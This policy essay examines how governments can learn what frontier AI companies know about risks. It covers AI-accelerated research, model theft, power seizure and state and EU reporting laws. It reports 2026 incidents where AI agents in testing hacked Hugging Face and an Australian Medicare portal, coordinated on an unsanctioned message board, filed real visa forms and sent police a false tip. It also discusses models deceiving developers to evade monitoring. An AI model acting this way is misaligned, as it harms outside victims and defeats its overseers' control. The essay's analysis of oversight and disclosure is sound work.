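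METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 checking how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast on the company's combined index of benchmarks since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right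 answers.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress has kept its old pace apart from one jump, but the argument fails once internal models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, so its research leaders and the few people who measure progress knew of the trend before anyone could infer it from products.

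Employees' impressions are weaker evidence. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what colleagues had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Time saved on one task may just move the delay to another, such as waiting for an experiment to run. People also judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026), in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, had already criticised a survey of the company's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and poor framing.

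Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the more detailed private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The published sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic was to a factor of two.

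Anthropic also removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Neither reason rules out showing the evidence to a government in confidence.

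### Theft of a model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters or monitoring, and the company can't cut off their access. Citizens then face the other threats from a criminal gang or a hostile state. The earliest sign is a weakness in how the company protects its weights, followed by unusual access or large transfers of data. The security team has this information and, for good reason, shares it with few people.

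Anthropic has changed its plans partly because of this risk. It postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could first improve the protection of its weights and raise its alignment standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution that no incident had prompted. The company also moved dozens of employees to security, monitoring and safeguards. Outsiders can learn from the announcement that Anthropic wanted better protection, but a counterintelligence service would need to know which attackers the existing protection could stop and whether a model already in use depended on it.

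A security assessment can become outdated overnight if an attacker finds a new flaw or an employee leaves with a grudge. News of a completed theft stays important much longer because nobody can take back a copied file.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. The staff who investigate misuse are the first to see this, as a pattern of requests across customer accounts. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts. Each developer sees only its own traffic, so a government that heard from several could recognise the same group behind attempts on all of them.

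### Fraud and mass persuasion

Fraud hurts people one at a time, through a false invoice or a call that imitates a relative's voice, and mass persuasion can mislead voters without their knowing who is behind it. Neither requires a frontier model. GPT-6.1 Terra's output costs $5 per million tokens, so a million different 200-word letters (about 300 tokens each) would cost about $1,500, excluding the small cost of the instructions.

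Because of that low cost, the most useful early sign is how people use a model, such as a group of new accounts producing similar messages to strangers. The developer's misuse investigators have this information. A sharp rise in persuasiveness in internal tests would also be worth knowing about. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes deception and manipulation among the dangerous abilities that developers could report to governments. These test results may stay valid until the next model, but information about a particular campaign can become useless within days, once the fraudsters open new accounts.

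The case for looking inside frontier companies is weakest for fraud. Fraudsters can run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, where no developer sees them, and banks and phone companies may notice the victims first. A developer's records would add to what the police already get from those sources, but couldn't replace it.

### Use of AI by a small group to seize power

People trying to take over a country by force or fraud have needed many helpers, some of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, analysts or administrators would weaken this protection against takeovers. Citizens could lose their vote and their legal rights even if nobody died in the takeover.

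Company insiders would have advantages in seizing power. They have access to helpful-only versions of a model, they control large amounts of computing power, and someone with enough authority could train a model to secretly favour him. Officials who control a powerful model could also try to seize power. The concern rests more on reasoning about future systems than on any known attempt, and today's models may be far from able to support one. But if a state waited for an attempt before acting, it might have no courts or elections left to respond with.

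Charnock and colleagues mention misuse by insiders and the concentration of power among the concerns about internal deployment. Several of the disclosures they propose would help reveal these threats: roughly how many employees can use each internal model and how senior they are, which uses the company forbids, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The earliest sign would be an exception to the company's rules, such as a version without safeguards that only a few executives can use, or a change to training that nobody else checked. Administrators of the access system and engineers who work on training would see such exceptions.

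The people who sign a company's reports could themselves be the threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is a low risk of "deliberately engineered misalignment", meaning harmful aims that someone trains into a model on purpose. Even if that is right, a company's leaders can't convincingly vouch for themselves on this point. Officials would need access records that executives can't edit, or employees who can speak to them safely. The list of people with access changes as staff are hired, but a hidden loyalty trained into a model could last as long as the model is in use, and might carry over into models it helps to train.

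### Who chooses the test and draws the line

A capability leads to harm only if someone wants to cause harm and gets past the safeguards, and the target is vulnerable. The developer knows about the model and the safeguards, while the state often knows more about hostile groups and the condition of its hospitals, so neither can work out the danger alone. A Critical rating is a reason for officials to compare the two sets of facts, but it doesn't mean an attack will follow.

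The developer also selects the test and decides what result counts as dangerous. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between its February and August risk reports. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold written for one generation of models can fit the next badly. But a reader who sees that models stayed below the thresholds in both reports might not realise that the thresholds had changed.

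Outside reviewers can look at the same evidence as a company and reach a different conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A few days later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below a similar threshold, and thezvi rejected this as incompatible with METR's estimate.

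Developers sometimes give their own models inconvenient ratings. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which obliged it to strengthen Astra's safeguards during development, and it delayed parts of the work to do so. Officials should ask for the results behind any rating, convenient or not, along with the version tested, the state of its safeguards and the threshold in force at the time.

| Threat | Harm to citizens | Earliest internal sign | Who has it | How fast it goes out of date |
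|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Hospitals, banks or utilities stop working | Jump in hacking tests with safeguards off | Evaluation team, then senior safety group | Weeks |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Poisoning or epidemic | Uplift in trials; gaps in filters; suspicious requests | Biosecurity specialists, engineers, misuse investigators | Trial results: months; requests: days |
| Agents outside their instructions | Damage to people unconnected with the task | Overstepping in tests; monitoring alerts | Alignment and security staff | With each round of training |
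| AI research done largely by AI | Later dangers arrive sooner | Faster gains in unreleased models; AI's share of research | Research leaders and those who measure progress | One to three months |
| Theft of a model | Other threats, beyond the developer's control | Weak protection of weights; unusual access | Security team | Weaknesses: days; a completed theft: lasting |
| Fraud and mass persuasion | Lost savings; misled voters | Coordinated accounts; jump in persuasion tests | Misuse investigators | Days for a campaign, months for a test |
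| Seizure of power by a small group | Lost votes and legal rights | Secret access or unreviewed changes to training | Access administrators, training engineers | Access lists: days; hidden loyalty: lasting |

The estimates of how fast each fact goes out of date are rough, but they suggest that a single reporting schedule wouldn't suit every fact. A quarterly summary is enough for the results of uplift trials, but suspicious requests and signs of theft are of little use unless someone passes them on the same day. Kolt and colleagues doubt that one agency should receive everything, and suggest that specialised cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients in their fields. Evidence about insiders should go to a recipient whom the company's leaders can't influence.

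## What must companies tell the state before anything goes wrong?

A standing reporting duty requires a company to send officials certain information at set times, whether or not anything has gone wrong, just as listed companies must publish regular accounts. The duties on frontier developers are recent. The European Union's took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's start in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026. Before any of these took effect, the United States briefly had a federal duty that covered something the state laws leave out.

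### Who should see what

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed sorting a developer's information by who should receive it. Only the government would receive information about how a company builds and uses its models, including the design of current and upcoming training runs, the compute and data that go into them, and the uses the company expects. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about dangers and safeguards. This consists of accidents and near misses, safety test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, and descriptions of how the company protects and monitors its models.

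The split is for commercial reasons. A rival could profit from a list of the data centres where a company trains its models, or of the biology papers it trains them on, and both are on the scheme's list of things to report. But learning how someone tricked the company's model would help the rival make its own safer. Kolt and colleagues admit that the line is hard to draw, because a better way of aligning a model is both a safeguard and an improvement to the product. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and two of his co-authors were employed there, which may explain why they designed the scheme to protect companies' secrets so carefully.

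Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. If the scheme were voluntary, developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. To receive information, public bodies would need the security to protect it, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal powers to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially.

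Kolt and colleagues do not settle when companies should report. A report could be due a fixed number of days before a model's release, or when the model reaches a certain level of ability, which is harder to define. Lawmakers have mostly tied reports to calendar dates and release dates.

### The federal duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The order required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training activities, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Kolt and colleagues point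 out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above the threshold, and any very large computing cluster, that they planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

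Officials would have heard about a training run before it began, when they had the most time to prepare but nobody yet knew what the model could do. None of the three state laws requires a company to announce a planned run. Such a duty is also weak if it rests on presidential authority, since the next president was able to end the order with just a signature.

### Three states, nearly one law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

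Most of the disclosures SB 53 requires are public. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it measures and handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card.

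A large developer must confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. It must do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the office.

Because of the word "any", this clause doesn't itself require a company to assess anything. The obligation comes indirectly from the company's published framework, which must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and which it must follow. So the company largely decides how much there will be to summarise.

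Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Anthropic therefore did not have to publish its report on Claude Mythos Preview until partners got access, at least five weeks after its own staff began using the model. In the meantime, unless there was a serious incident, the law required Anthropic to send California only the confidential summary, and only if one fell due in those weeks.

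New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As chips became cheaper, that cost threshold would have exempted increasingly powerful models. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, and the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

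Most of the remaining differences favour the state. Under the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), which set the final wording, a developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies and can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, without going back to the legislature. Large developers share the office's running costs.

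Large developers also have to register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the Act's section on registration, bars them from building or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to mention any models. The company must renew it at least every two years. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

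Illinois uses the same compute and revenue tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and has put its emergency management agency in charge. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a duty to send that agency "regular summaries" of the risks from internal use. A May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), required these every three months unless the agency agreed to a different interval. Large developers must publish their frameworks from 1 January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law also requires outside audits, its largest addition to the two laws it is modeled on.

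### Europe asks earlier and about more models

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. Of the rules now in force, this is the closest to the advance notice that the Commerce Department wanted. Unlike New York's registration, which covers only the company, the EU notice covers a particular model.

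Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU AI Office a Model Report with their test results and safety reasoning when they put a model on the European market. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must explain how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. European officials can therefore learn a good deal about internal use, but largely after it has happened.

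For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get the developer's general safety framework, which describes its procedures. Kwon and Casper argue that many internal models fall under the EU AI Act anyway. Under one of its recitals (explanatory notes at the front of an EU law), a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. The argument is weaker for a system that runs entirely outside Europe.

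| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks due from January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵, or by decision of the Commission |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
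| Notice that a company or model exists | None | Company registers every two years | A disclosure section in the May version | Notice of each model within two weeks |
| Report on internal use | Summary every three months, or as the developer chooses | Summary every three months, or as the office agrees | Regular summaries | Mainly the general framework until the model is on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | EU AI Office |
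| Who may read the confidential part | Staff with a specific need to know | Authorised staff, and other agencies the office chooses | Closed to public requests in the May version | AI Office staff, under confidentiality rules |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Enforcement by the agency and attorney general | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

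For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while a first violation in California or New York costs at most $1 million. A developer that wanted to hide something important might see the American fine as a minor expense. It would probably worry more about damage to its reputation or a lawsuit that used the false report as evidence.

### Models the state doesn't know to ask about

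Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in regulating internal models. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to an activity, demands information, and then checks whether the company complies. But whether the law applies to an internal model depends on the model's training compute, abilities and uses. The company has these facts, and the regulator can't demand them until it knows that the law applies.

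The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and even model weights. But the department would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's main sanction, a ban on releasing models that don't comply, would have no effect on a company that never releases its model. Such a company could violate the act for years by running a powerful system without anyone outside noticing.

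The problem is smaller for the best-known developers, because officials don't need a register to find Google or OpenAI and can guess that each has something better than its public product. But officials don't have a list of the models. New York's registration identifies the developers, most of whom officials already knew, and Kwon and Casper note that it reveals nothing about which internal systems those developers run. The RAISE Act's office might be able to fix this itself by using its rule-making power to require a list of internal models above the threshold.

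A company without customers can escape some of these duties. A start-up might raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and use it only for its own research. With no revenue, it wouldn't be a large frontier developer in any of the three states unless it belonged to a richer group. It wouldn't owe California or New York a summary of internal risks, or have to register in New York. It would still have to report a serious incident, but the fines in California's and New York's laws apply only to large developers. Lawmakers chose the revenue test to spare small companies, but the company most likely to escape it is one that uses its models only internally. A test based on compute spending would cover such a company, as would the reports on computing clusters that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

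Even companies that the laws clearly cover have room to interpret them. California's and New York's laws require a developer's framework to explain how it reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are big enough to require a new public report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it could be considerably more capable, though no single change seemed worth reporting. The quarterly summary would describe the system at one moment, and the state would have no technical means of checking the description.

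### What a useful report would contain

None of these laws specifies what a summary of internal risk should say. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about the abilities, uses, safeguards and management of internal models. They would give priority to four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
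- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about abilities would probably add the most to what officials are told now. A company can answer it in a sentence ("our internal model is much better at breaking into computer systems than anything we sell") without revealing how it built the model, and a cybersecurity agency that received that answer would know to start preparing.

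Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report what share of their computing power for running models goes to internal models. A model can often do better with more computing time on a problem, so this share hints at abilities that training compute doesn't reveal. Disclosing it could also alarm competitors and speed up a race, so they suggest that companies share only a rough figure or give the details only to regulators.

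A company would have to report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. If this rule had been in force in February 2026, it would probably have required Anthropic to report when its staff started using Mythos Preview. To limit the work, a company could confirm its previous report each quarter if the risks hadn't changed, but it would have to give a full account after a large jump in ability. The company would still decide which changes were significant. Charnock and colleagues admit that having to report often could tempt it to rush its reports or do them badly.

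Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that officials can use if the claims prove false. DuPont's 20 years of silence about PFOA are a reason for more caution. A written record deters a company only if it expects someone to check the record against the facts, and Charnock and colleagues agree that a report is hard to verify without access to the models. A true summary can also leave out what matters, as Anthropic's public statement in August about the speed of its research did.

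### Does training compute pick out the right models?

A company can work out before training whether it will cross a threshold in operations. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training data

The six stands for about two operations per weight to process each token and about four to work out how the weight should change. A model with 500 billion weights and 34 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the American line. (For designs that use only some of their weights on each token, only those count.)

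Outsiders can also roughly check a company's claim to be below the line. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 such chips reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days and the European line in about three. With 10,000 chips, reaching 10²⁶ takes over nine months. An official who knows how many chips a company has can therefore judge whether its claim is plausible. Nobody could check a claim about how dangerous a model is in this way.

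But the threshold becomes a worse measure of danger every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, a model as capable as one that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take only 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would no longer be a frontier model under American state law, though it would still be above the European threshold. At the same time, companies are spending more on compute, so more unremarkable models cross both thresholds and officials receive more reports that don't matter.

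Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could also let a small model inherit much of a large one's ability while staying below SB 53's compute threshold, at least on a narrow reading of the law. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and any later changes to the model, but doesn't mention the compute another model used to generate the training data. A recital of the EU AI Act does include that compute.

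The state laws also cover only models with broad training data and general uses, so they exclude specialised models, such as a purely biological one, however much compute the training uses. The 2023 order, by contrast, set a compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, because a model that designs proteins or viruses could be dangerous at a far smaller size.

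Lawmakers have built in some ways to adjust which models the rules cover. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify those definitions. The legislature would have to act for any update to take effect. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

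Kwon and Casper consider what could replace or supplement training compute as the test for which systems a law covers. The law could apply to any system that does important work for the company, can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This fits the danger better, but officials would have to trust the company's description of the system. The law could instead apply once a company has used a certain amount of compute to run a model, which is easier to measure but may not reflect the risk. Training compute seems most useful for deciding which companies must register and list their models. What they then report, and how often, should depend on what the models can do and what the company lets them do.

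### Cost and trade secrets

The direct cost of reporting looks small for companies of this size. If the summaries took several specialists all year and cost $1 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to file them. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company must take an inventory of its internal models. A developer that can't produce this inventory has a safety problem. The slight differences between three states' forms and schedules add some needless work, which a shared form could avoid.

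An indirect drawback may be more serious. Kolt and colleagues warn that requiring companies to hand over test results could discourage them from testing rigorously, since a company that doesn't look for a danger has nothing to report. SB 53 could have this effect because it calls for a summary of "any assessment" and leaves the developer to describe its own method. The remedy is to require certain tests as well as their results. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them.

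Companies also fear that a candid report will be used against them in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability arising from its reporting. If the rule were too broad, a company could escape responsibility for a danger just by reporting it. A narrower rule could bar the report itself as evidence but let victims prove the same facts in other ways.

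The trade secrets objection is strongest for details such as how a company trains its models, and weakest for a statement of what the models can do. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies already give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed plans for their trials before testing a medicine on people. Regulators protect much of that information from competitors. The state laws also let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, if they explain the removal as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The laws exempt the confidential summaries from public records requests.

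Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who could use it. In California, the summaries go to an office that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and it may have nobody who can judge a claim about a model's hacking ability. The clause that allows the state to pass reports on to the federal government mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, although Kwon and Casper describe the state as free to share reports. If a quarterly summary showed that an internal model could break into hospital networks, the office would have no clear authority under SB 53 to send it to CAISI or the NSA, while New York's office would have that authority under its own state's law.

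## How does a government learn that a system has gone wrong?

A government needs incident reports because a quarterly summary comes too late to warn anyone of an attack that began this morning. An incident report is a notice about one particular event that a company sends soon after discovering it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half of these affected someone outside the company. The article's writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts his own tally at more than 80, though a security vendor has some commercial interest in a high number.

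### Six cases from 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It said so publicly the next day.

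An earlier case took longer to emerge. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by the government's count, or 83 with both dates in Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September.

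Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (PBS News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office asks whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, so Anthropic probably discovered the problem around then. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it.

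In October Anthropic disclosed several less serious cases. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form, but it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, but MeriTalk, citing the *New York Times*, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026, which seems more likely. Another Claude model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

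| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Authority told | Published | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public |
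| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Probably about 23 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Unknown | Unknown | About September | Google confirmed it; first finder unknown |
| Claude submits 20 visa forms | May (1) and August (19) | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic told the police, who published first |

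The delays below follow from those dates. Where only the month is known, they are ranges.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to authority | Event to authority | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the first day | Unknown | Unknown | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 55 days | 29 days | 84 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations (earliest event) | 84–113 days | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 days |
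| Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 4 months |
| Visa forms (the one in May) | About 4–5 months | 8–17 days | 130–160 days | 131–161 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | 83 days |

### Most of the delay came before anyone noticed

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" their case unacceptable. Detection took up nearly all of that delay. If both companies had told the authorities on the day they found out, the wait would have been 72 days instead of 81 in Philadelphia, and 55 instead of 84 in Australia. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident cannot shorten the time before discovery.

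The companies had the evidence during that time but hadn't looked at it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began reviewing its records in July, starting with tests of hacking ability and later adding other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. So one victim's announcement led OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic, to find incidents they had missed. The congressional letter asks Anthropic whether it collected network logs from its test environments and who, if anyone, had the job of reading them. According to the letter, the company had not answered an earlier version of this question.

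No government is known to have detected any of the six cases itself. Philadelphia's spam filter caught the tip, but the police didn't know that an AI model had written it. Australia is investigating why its systems missed the breach. Officials may notice such behaviour sooner when they run the tests themselves, as UK AISI did when models it was testing acted on the live internet. Private outsiders can also help. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that presumably belonged to OpenAI.

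OpenAI's 29 days of silence after finding the Medicare breach are harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Six days after the email, it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and six reports, none of which appeared to mention Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* (2026) reports that the framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". A flaw that could still be open in the victim's system may be a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay a private warning, because the victim needs the warning to close the flaw.

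The Australian government then lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. Staff read the email the next afternoon, but Australia's cyber agency heard about it only on 15 September, and the prime minister's office nine days after it arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A staffed contact point for AI developers would cost a government little and could have prevented most of this delay.

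These six cases include only incidents that surfaced, so they can't show how long a typical incident takes to surface. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* mentions an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define identically. Only California's law was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the definition against what the public knew about the attack that month. In simplified form, it covers four kinds of event:

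- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

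The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception category could still apply. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but under these laws a loss of control counts only if it hurts someone.

Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is debatable. They went beyond their restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena point out that they may just have used every available means to finish the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. This strengthens the argument that they subverted OpenAI's controls, though agents can break a rule without trying to deceive anyone.

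The exception for tests probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure attacks inside a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The requirement of materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do in the worst case. A break-in with no injuries and limited financial harm is also far less severe than mass casualties. A lawyer for the state could reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, as happened here. A company's lawyer could answer that the law also requires a risk of harm on a very large scale. Both readings are plausible, and the company is the first to decide which applies.

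Arnold and Llerena think this gets the order wrong. Officials want a report partly to find out whether an event reveals a greater danger, but these laws require a company to report the event only if it is already known to reveal one. The other five cases don't fit the definition any better. On the public facts, none of them injured anyone, and the visa forms and the false tip involved no known deception of the developer. The companies could probably have told California nothing about any of the six without breaking the law.

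Even a mandatory report might have contained little. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) says reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, what incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, whether similar things had happened before, and when the company plans to restart the models.

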